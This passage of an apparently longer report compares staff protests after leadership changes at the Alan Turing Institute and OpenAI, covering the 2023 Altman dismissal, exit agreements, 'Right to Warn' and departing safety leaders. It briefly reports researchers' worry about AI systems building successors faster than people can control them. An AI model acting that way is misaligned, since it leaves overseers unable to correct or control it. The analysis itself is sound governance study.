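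Silence could equally mean that staff were fairly content. Many may have carried on testing models much as before. A vacancy can also give career staff more freedom, as Rutherford suggested of other agencies. Those who felt strongly about the old mission may have left in 2025, leaving colleagues who accepted the new one. At the EPA, Golden had to interview senior staff at least seven years after Gorsuch resigned to learn how most of them had responded to her.

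## The Alan Turing Institute, 2024–26

Staff of the Alan Turing Institute complained in writing several times in 2024 and 2025, so the order of events there is much easier to follow than at CAISI. The institute is a British research charity founded in 2015 and has no regulatory powers. The government provided most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024, and a research council had awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The council is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research funding.

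| Date | Leadership, government and funding | Staff action |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The institute appoints Jean Innes as chief executive | |
| February 2024 | It names four new science directors, all men | |
| March 2024 | | About 180 staff sign a letter on diversity and inclusion |
| April 2024 | An independent review criticises the institute's governance | |
| October 2024 | A redundancy consultation begins, affecting about 140 of 440 staff | |
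| December 2024 | | 93 staff tell the board they lack confidence in the executives |
| Before August 2025 | | Someone complains anonymously to UKRI |
| July 2025 | The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demands a turn to defence | |
| August 2025 | | Staff complain to the Charity Commission and speak to the BBC |
| 4 September 2025 | Innes announces her resignation | |
| February 2026 | The institute names George Williamson as her successor | |
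| March 2026 | The Charity Commission closes its case | |
| 1 April 2026 | The institute announces that its chair, Doug Gurr, has resigned | |

### Complaints to the board, the funder and the regulator

The first of these protests was about the appointment of four directors to carry out the institute's new strategy. Loughborough University's *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed* called their appointment a "key milestone". About two-fifths of the staff signed a letter objecting to the institute's approach to diversity, and the story soon reached the press.

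In December 2024, 93 employees, about a fifth of the staff, signed a stronger letter asking the board to intervene because they no longer had confidence in the executive leadership. They complained about the redundancies, the institute's lack of direction and poor decisions by executives, and wrote that trust in the leadership had fallen catastrophically.

This letter falls under more than one route. It went to the board, an internal channel, but its 93 signatures also made it a petition. It was then leaked to newspapers, which were reporting it by 11 December. The leak went outside official channels, and some signatories may not have agreed to it.

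The complaint to UKRI went through an external official channel, since UKRI oversees the institute's funding. Press reports do not give its date, so it may have come before or after the letter to the board. The institute said that an independent investigation of this complaint had found no concerns. UKRI told Civil Society that it had passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team rather than investigate it, because the institute is a separate legal entity.

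Both statements can be true if that team hired an outside investigator. But someone who complained to the funder because they distrusted the institute would have seen the complaint sent straight back to it, and would have had good reason to try a body with powers of its own. No source reports that staff went to the regulator for this reason.

In August 2025 staff complained to an external official channel, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reports that the Commission was at an early stage of assessing the complaint and had not opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that by 5 September the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case,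 a lesser step.

The whistleblowers also went outside official channels by speaking to the BBC. *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, from the BBC, reports that they asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. The BBC saw their complaint before the institute's leaders did, so the leaders had to answer accusations they had not read.

The official complaints broadly fit the tendency, described earlier, to turn to more independent recipients over time, but the disclosures to the press do not. Newspapers had been reporting the staff's letters since March 2024, and in August 2025 staff spoke to reporters without waiting for the regulator to fail.

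### The allegations and the replies

Staff accused the institute's leaders, in the complaint to the Charity Commission, of misusing public funds, presiding over a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver its mission. DIGIT reports that they also complained of unstable governance and leadership, too little transparency about spending, and a culture "defined by fear and defensiveness". They said the leadership had taken no meaningful action when they raised these concerns earlier.

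They also feared that the institute would collapse if the government withdrew its £100 million. They were partly worried about their own jobs, but a charity regulator might also be concerned about a collapse. The alleged misuse of funds is harder to assess, because the phrase can mean anything from dishonesty to spending on projects that achieve little.

Gurr and Innes wrote to staff in mid-August. They said they had not seen the complaint, and they did not respond directly to the claims about a culture of "retaliation". Gurr said the institute would do more defence work but continue some of its work on health and the environment. He also said a new senior group of government officials and institute staff was already meeting. The whistleblowers called the response "performative" and said nothing had changed.

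Gurr gave a firmer answer in an interview that October. The BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'* quotes him as saying there was "no substance" to a number of the accusations. He said a third party had investigated them independently, but did not name it.

The institute had already cited an independent investigation in August, when answering questions about the earlier complaint to UKRI. If Gurr meant the same investigation, it had ended before the institute's leaders knew what was in the complaint to the Charity Commission, though it may have covered some of the same claims. Without the investigator's name or the findings, outsiders can't tell how much weight his answer deserves.

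### The turn to defence and Innes's resignation

In a July 2025 letter, Kyle told the institute to make defence and national security a core part of its work. He warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding, and wanted reforms to make it less dependent on government money from 2026–27. He also wrote that the institute's leadership should reflect its new focus and that executives should have a "relevant background", according to The Independent's *Chief of UK's leading AI institute resigns after staff unrest*.

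UKTN's *CEO of Britain's national AI body resigns* reports that the institute had already scrapped dozens of projects under a strategy called Turing 2.0, to concentrate on health, the environment and defence. Staff on the remaining projects therefore had to wonder whether their work would survive another change of priorities.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, about nine weeks after Kyle's letter and less than four weeks after the first reports of the complaint to the regulator. She said the institute's transformation was coming to an end and it was time for new leadership. Government sources pointed to Kyle's letter, according to The Guardian's *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025). A source familiar with the internal debate told The Guardian that her departure showed the institute had taken the letter seriously.

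The staff protests probably contributed too. Innes had lost the confidence of many of her staff, which left her in a weak position to resist a minister who controlled most of her budget. But none of these sources reports that the board asked her to leave, and people in government had an interest in presenting her exit as a result of Kyle's letter.

Kyle and the whistleblowers both wanted new leaders, but for different reasons. Kyle wanted executives who knew the defence world. In the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*, the whistleblowers said Innes's resignation was only the "first step" and that the board and the other executives should follow. They wanted leaders who could win the confidence of staff and regulators as well as the government, and in that statement they did not ask the institute to give up its defence work.

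Later that month Lord Vallance, a minister who had sat on the panel that chose Innes in 2023, told Parliament that the institute was independent and was handling its consultation on cutting projects internally (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute is legally independent, but Kyle had just told it what kind of executives it needed. The government was therefore influencing who led the institute while leaving those leaders to decide how to treat its staff.

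### The Charity Commission's decision and the position in 2026

In March 2026 the Charity Commission gave the institute's trustees formal regulatory advice and closed the case without a statutory inquiry. It would probably have gone further if it had found serious misuse of money, but it would have had little reason to give formal advice if the complaint had no substance. The advice was addressed to the trustees, who are legally responsible for running the charity, not to the executives named in the staff's 2024 letter.

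Mark Girolami led the institute until Williamson could take over. Williamson had been running His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for national security, so he had the kind of background Kyle had asked for. Innes was due to leave by the end of 2025 and Williamson to start in May 2026. If both kept to these dates, the vacancy lasted about four months.

Gurr left to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and Vanessa Lawrence, a deputy chair, replaced him temporarily. The institute had lost both its chief executive and its chair within about seven months of Innes's announcement. The whistleblowers had wanted changes on the board, but Gurr's move to another prominent post is not good evidence that they forced him out.

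A day after the news about Gurr, UKRI published a review of the institute, which UKTN covered on 2 April in *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026). The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also called for more transparent decisions about priorities and the return of external scientific scrutiny, and both recommendations overlap with some of the staff's complaints.

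UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress". Value for money is the funder's concern, though, and an institute can improve it without regaining its staff's trust.

Williamson seems to define defence fairly broadly. According to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, he argued in October that Britain should develop its own AI in case other countries cut off access to theirs, and that climate problems were part of national security. Some environmental researchers may therefore be able to continue their work under the new mission.

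### What caused the protests

Staff wrote to the board nine months before Innes resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused the protests. When they wrote, she had been chief executive for 17 months and Gurr had been chair since 2022. By the turnover measures used earlier, the institute's leadership was stable when the protests began.

Turnover below the chief executive may have mattered more. The chief technology officer and some senior directors left before Innes did, and staff cited unstable leadership in their complaint to the regulator. But after Innes resigned, employees also objected that some board members and executives had been in their posts for many years, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*.

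The redundancies better explain the letter to the board, which staff sent two months after the consultation began. Civil Society reports that they warned the board that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk. Staff still faced possible redundancy the following summer, when about 50 of the more than 400 had been told they were at risk.

It would help to know how many of the 93 signatories were among the 140 people affected by the consultation. If the signatures had been spread evenly across the institute, the number would have been

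93 × 140/440 ≈ 30

A much higher number would suggest that people signed mainly to protect their jobs. No press report gives the figure.

UnHerd (2025), an opinion site, said the complaint to the Charity Commission came from employees who were angry that the institute had cut their projects. This may be true of some of them, though a personal grievance does not make an allegation false. Anger over the cuts does not explain the letter of March 2024, which about 180 people signed seven months before the redundancy consultation. The institute also had critics outside its staff. *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (Times Higher Education, 2024) reports that the independent review of April 2024 concluded that the institute's governance was holding it back.

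The number of signatures fell by almost half between March and December 2024, although more people had reason to complain by December. Some may have been reluctant to sign a letter of no confidence while their employer was deciding whom to dismiss. Others may have objected to the appointments but still trusted Innes. Signature counts are therefore a poor measure of how discontent changed over the year.

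Kyle's demand for defence work came too late to explain either letter, but it probably influenced the complaint to the regulator a month later. Charity Times reported that staff linked the institute's problems to the demand. Kyle's threat to the funding turned a dispute about management into one about whether the charity could survive, which gave the regulator a clearer reason to consider the complaint.

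Most likely, poor governance and job cuts started the conflict and the threat to the funding then made it worse. In December 2024 staff still hoped that the board would deal with the executives. By September 2025 the whistleblowers wanted to replace the board as well. The reports do not say how many people were behind the later complaint or whether they had signed the earlier letter, so this loss of trust in the board may not apply to the staff as a whole.

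## OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023

The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the staff told the directors to resign because of the dismissal. Five days after it, Altman had won his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. At the Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, staff asked their board to act against the executives.

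### A non-profit board with power over a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people in every subject, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital through a commercial arm, but the non-profit's board kept control. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the non-profit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

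The board was OpenAI's highest oversight body and could hire, evaluate and dismiss the chief executive. Most directors were independent and held no shares, so they could put the mission ahead of profit without losing money. Altman had said that the board should be able to fire him.

Investors typically lead the boards of start-ups, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out, but OpenAI's investors could not remove its directors. Even Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion since 2019, had no board seat. Employees had no vote either, since the board chose its own members.

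### Complaints about Altman before the dismissal

Senior staff had taken concerns about Altman to the directors well before any became public. Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether the witnesses were right about Altman. The witnesses were also recalling events from about two or more years earlier.

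Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Turnover on the board therefore helped make the dismissal possible.

The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. According to Fortune (2026), he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, and said this behavior had hurt trust and productivity. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he had spent months gathering the material. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear,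 and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In one example from Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She testified that this was untrue.

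Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight led to his dismissal, rather than any single incident. Tasha McCauley, another director, said the directors had little confidence that they were well enough informed to make decisions, Courthouse News reports. Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, recalled "extreme concern" on the board that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, though she now works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him.

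Complaints made through an internal channel had therefore led the directors to act, but the directors checked very little first. Sutskever conceded that he had believed Murati without asking the other people involved, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to those people. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Three chief executives in five days

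| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, makes Murati interim chief executive and removes Greg Brockman as chair; Brockman resigns as president |
| 18–19 November | Executives press the directors to resign and bring Altman back |
| Night of 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch; Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman |
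| Monday 20 November | Staff publish their letter; Sutskever signs it and says he regrets his part in the dismissal |
| Night of 21–22 November | The two sides agree on Altman's return |
| 29 November | Altman formally resumes his post under a new board |

Three people led OpenAI in five days, and the two interim heads lasted about two days each. Both challenged the board that had appointed them. Murati pushed for Altman's reinstatement, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That weekend, the directors also briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever described the talks in his deposition and said he had opposed the idea.

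Few people left. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three researchers, including research director Jakub Pachocki, left after Brockman on the first day. They returned with Altman, who told staff on 29 November, in messages he and Taylor published together, that the company had not lost a single employee.

Altman returned as chief executive, so the lasting turnover was on the board. On the morning of 17 November its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. By 29 November only D'Angelo remained. Bret Taylor had become chair, the economist Larry Summers had joined, and Microsoft was to have a non-voting observer.

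### What the staff demanded

InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". These accusations are close to judgements of ability and benevolence, two of the factors in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. The signatories also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, so the second change of leader added to their anger over the first.

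| Demand | Result by 29 November |
|---|---|
| All the directors resign | Three of the four left |
| The board appoints two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both returned to their jobs, but not to the board |

If the directors refused, the signatories wrote, they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft.

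About 500 of some 770 employees, roughly 65%, had signed the letter when it became public on Monday. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Press accounts do not name who organised the letter. Murati, Sutskever and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, all joined the threat to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. Murati later testified that she had feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and to Musk's company xAI. A key part of her plan to hold the company together was to rally staff around two large partners, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, which relays a report by Forbes. This suggests that senior executives helped the revolt, but it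 doesn't establish that Murati organised the letter.

The Guardian reports that the letter reached the press through Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher. The letter therefore went outside official channels, although its signatories included the chief technology officer and a sitting board member.

### Why the threat worked

An employee who thought the board was wrong to dismiss Altman had nobody to appeal to. The board had the final say on complaints inside OpenAI, and a regulator could have done little because the directors had the legal power to dismiss him. A formal complaint would probably have failed even if everyone who read it thought the decision was foolish.

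But the directors' legal power was of little use without staff. One researcher wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Microsoft made the threat to leave believable by assuring employees it had jobs for all of them, and Salesforce offered to match their pay, according to Fortune (2023). In Hirschman's terms, exit usually weakens voice, but here the employees' voice was powerful mostly because they might leave.

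Signing as a group also protected the employees, as the earlier formula for the value of a route, 100*p* − *c*, can illustrate. Suppose that one employee who threatens to leave has a 1% chance of changing the board's mind and would suffer career damage of 20. The threat is then worth 1 − 20 = −19. If 700 colleagues make the same threat and another employer has promised jobs, the chance might rise to 60% and the damage fall to 5, which makes signing worth 60 − 5 = 55. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is real enough, since a board that can punish one dissenter can hardly dismiss 97% of its staff.

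The directors did not give in at once. The Irish Times reports that they were ready to test whether staff would quit. They had reason to doubt the threat, because the signatories had written only that they "may choose to resign". A former employee in touch with current staff later called it "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which relays interviews by Business Insider.

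The force of a threat to destroy the company also depends on whether the directors want to save it. The signatories complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled Toner saying something similar to executives. A director who held this view could have refused to give in if the result would have been OpenAI's closure. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research at a company with no non-profit board above it, which is hard to defend as a gain for safety.

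Besides the staff letter, the board faced legal threats from investors and demands for evidence from Shear. Nobody can say whether the directors would have held out against the letter alone, or whether the investors could have won without the staff.

### Why 747 people signed

#### Loyalty and an unexplained decision

Many employees wanted Altman back. Large numbers of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and he answered many of the posts with heart emojis. But their admiration for him is hard to separate from their anger at how the board had acted. The directors had announced that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them without giving the staff an example.

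People with no particular loyalty to Altman made the same objection. PYMNTS reports that Shear promised to investigate a process that he thought had "seriously damaged our trust". Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

The directors may have said little because the details would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as their sources. This is an inference from the memo's contents, but any board that acts on confidential complaints faces a similar problem, since protecting its sources can prevent it from explaining why it removed a leader.

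Some signatories did not trust Altman at all. Sutskever, for one, had accused him of lying in the memo to the independent directors. 

Signing the employee letter that called for Altman's return was weak evidence of trust in him. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati thought Altman deceptive but still wanted him to stay, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

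#### The share sale

OpenAI employees were about to sell shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, but Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive was still willing to go ahead if he returned, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

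One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, "but millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". This is a single anonymous account, but anyone with shares to sell had that incentive. It also fits the description of the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff, since employees who left would have lost the share sale too. Sutskever, who held shares, testified that he had not been worried about losing them.

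#### Peer pressure

Wccftech relays a Business Insider report in which several current and former employees said the move to Microsoft was a bluff, and some said they had felt pressure to sign. The published letter listed signatories by name, so colleagues could see who was missing. This kind of pressure grows with the list, because an employee who hasn't signed is one of 270 when 500 people have signed and one of 30 when 740 have.

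One would expect the jump from about 500 to 747 signatures in a day if latecomers were following the crowd, but also if people with the same opinion heard of the letter at different times.

We cannot tell from the final count which motive mattered most, because only about 23 people did not sign. Even if none of them owned shares, hundreds of others might have signed for reasons unrelated to money. We could learn more from the order in which people signed, matched with their shareholdings and teams. On current evidence, fear that the company would collapse explains the most signatures, since it could have motivated people who cared about their shares, their colleagues or the mission, including some who distrusted Altman.

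### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024 contains these main findings:

- A breakdown of trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not.
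- The board's public statement had given its reasons accurately.
- The directors acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They did not expect to destabilise the company.
- They had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding gives Altman only limited support, because a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. The summary also contains no statement that the directors' complaints were false. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

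OpenAI did not publish the lawyers' report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check their reasoning. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

The finding on safety and Murati's testimony about the skipped review can both be right, because Sutskever's memo presented that episode as an example of lying. Sutskever knew of it second-hand, and he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review after all. Still, a chief executive who misleads colleagues about a safety check creates a safety problem as well as a trust problem, so safety and trust are less separate than the summary suggests.

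### A revolt against the oversight body

This is the clearest case so far of a change of leader causing insiders to act outside official channels. Three days after the dismissal, the letter's signatories demanded that the board reverse it. The directors had announced no cuts and no new mission, unlike the managers who sent Peele to the gypsum plant or the president who sent Gorsuch to the EPA. But the dismissal did change the company's prospects, so even here the loss of the leader came with a threat to people's jobs and money.

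The staff used their power against the board, which was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Some objected to the arrangement itself, not only to the four directors. An employee who posts as "roon" wrote of the "total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions", a post that Reason (2023) quotes with approval. Distrust after a change of leader may therefore lead staff to demand weaker oversight, or at least overseers the chief executive prefers. It would be a mistake to count the staff's open letter as support for stronger safeguards.

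The settlement left the non-profit board in control of OpenAI. The new directors had more experience of running large organisations than those they replaced, and they added committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. By May 2026 the non-profit's board had eight members including Altman, and all but one also sat on the board of the commercial company, according to Courthouse News. Nearly all the directors meant to hold the company to its mission are therefore also responsible for its business.

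Several safety leaders have left OpenAI since 2024, and some have criticised it publicly. An executive who now has doubts about Altman can use the hotline or write to the directors, as Sutskever did. But the directors would know, when weighing the complaint, that three of the four who acted on Sutskever's lost their seats within two weeks.

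## Departing safety leaders and public staff statements at AI developers, 2024–26

Sam Altman has run OpenAI since he returned in November 2023, but the people in charge of its safety work have changed repeatedly. Over the same period, current and former employees have published open letters, resigned publicly and complained to a regulator. Comparing the dates can show whether these protests followed the changes in safety leadership. Anthropic is a useful comparison because its founders have largely stayed in charge.

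### Who has led safety work at OpenAI

OpenAI has spread its safety work across several teams. Superalignment looked for ways to control future systems more capable than people. Preparedness tests whether models could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safety Systems works on current models and products. AGI Readiness advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission among staff and the public.

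| Team | Head | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 – May 2024 | Both resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 – July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 – about April 2025 | He took another job at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Since early 2026 | Still in post in July 2026 |
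| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | He resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 – early 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the team; he became chief futurist and later left |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | She left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 – July 2026 | He left during a reorganisation |
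| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026 | Interim head |

OpenAI's Preparedness team had no dedicated head for roughly 10 of the 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026. During that time, a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw the work. The vacancy ended when OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that he was still there after the July reshuffle.

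In that reshuffle, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its former head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster and that coordinating safety work had become harder, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the reshuffle was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research lead.

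Safety staff who work alongside developers can catch problems before the main decisions about a model are final, but they may find it harder to oppose a launch when their boss is also responsible for research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sets out both arguments.

Most of the departing leaders didn't complain in public. Heidecke did not cite any disagreement over safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026). Achiam, who announced in the same month that he was leaving after nearly nine years, said he had no single reason and could now pursue the company's mission from outside. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left within a year of joining, and neither she nor the company announced her departure.

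### Leike's criticism and the exit agreements

Leike and Sutskever both resigned from OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and that his team, Superalignment, had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, but the team lasted ten months.

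Leike's posts can't be evidence that losing a leader drives staff to protest, because he was the leader who left. The dispute he described caused both his resignation as a head of safety and his public criticism of the company as he left.

Sutskever's polite farewell is also hard to interpret. On the day Leike posted his criticism, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Many employees held shares worth far more than their salaries, so they had a strong financial reason to be polite or say nothing.

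Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement terms. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it, and that it embarrassed him. Within a week of the news report, the company told former employees it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel their shares.

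The low number of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they trusted OpenAI. Any rise in criticism afterwards is also hard to interpret, because people could then voice old objections at much less risk.

### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. By contrast, 747 employees had signed a letter under their own names in November 2023, but Altman and most of the management supported them.

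The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
- Staff could raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
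- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. The reply did not fully address the fourth demand, protection for staff who speak outside official channels when those channels fail.

The dispute over exit agreements explains the letter's demands better than the resignations of Superalignment's leaders do. The signatories asked mostly for protection for people who speak up, and did not ask OpenAI to rebuild the team or bring anyone back. The letter came 18 days after Leike's criticism, but Kokotajlo, who helped organise it, had left before Superalignment's leaders did because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

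In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC, the US securities regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid contracts that stop people from reporting possible securities violations. The complaint went through an official channel outside the company, but the Washington Post soon reported on it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

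The SEC could act on unlawful contracts, but it had no general power to decide whether a company was training a model too quickly. The factory workers Gouldner studied could similarly file a grievance about their contract, but not about the end of management's earlier leniency. The official complaint may therefore have covered only those whistleblower concerns that a regulator could act on.

### Public resignations since late 2024

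Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and published a long explanation. He wanted to write without the company's restrictions and to be a more independent voice. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He criticized the whole industry, but in a friendly tone.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked under Brundage, left about a month later. In a published farewell message to colleagues, she said she was unsettled by the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She also gave Brundage's departure and the end of his team as reasons for thinking she could do more outside the company. This is the clearest case at OpenAI of an employee naming turnover among safety leaders as a reason to leave, though her message was mild and she also mentioned other changes at the company.

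Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left around the same time. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned with a New York Times essay objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. Neither researcher's main complaint was a change of leader.

David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, explaining in The Atlantic that he objected to its culture and its unsafe approach to development, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. He argued that before building more capable models, developers need new science to ensure that those models make safe decisions. Kommersant calls him head of safety, but Glaese had run the safety teams since July and Jain was interim head of Safety Systems, so Robinson's departure should not count as another change at the top of OpenAI's safety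 work.

### A letter that employers supported

The largest public statement by AI staff in this period was *Pacing the Frontier*, which was not a protest against their employers. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, all from companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 signatures, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

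The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

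Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the open letter, as did several of the company's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, offering to help the government and other developers create the necessary tools. Employees who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with some of the most senior people in their company.

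A signature is stronger evidence of distrust when distrustful employees are much more likely to sign than trusting ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of a company's staff distrust its leaders.

| Letter | Distrustful staff who sign | Trusting staff who sign | Signatories who distrust the leaders |
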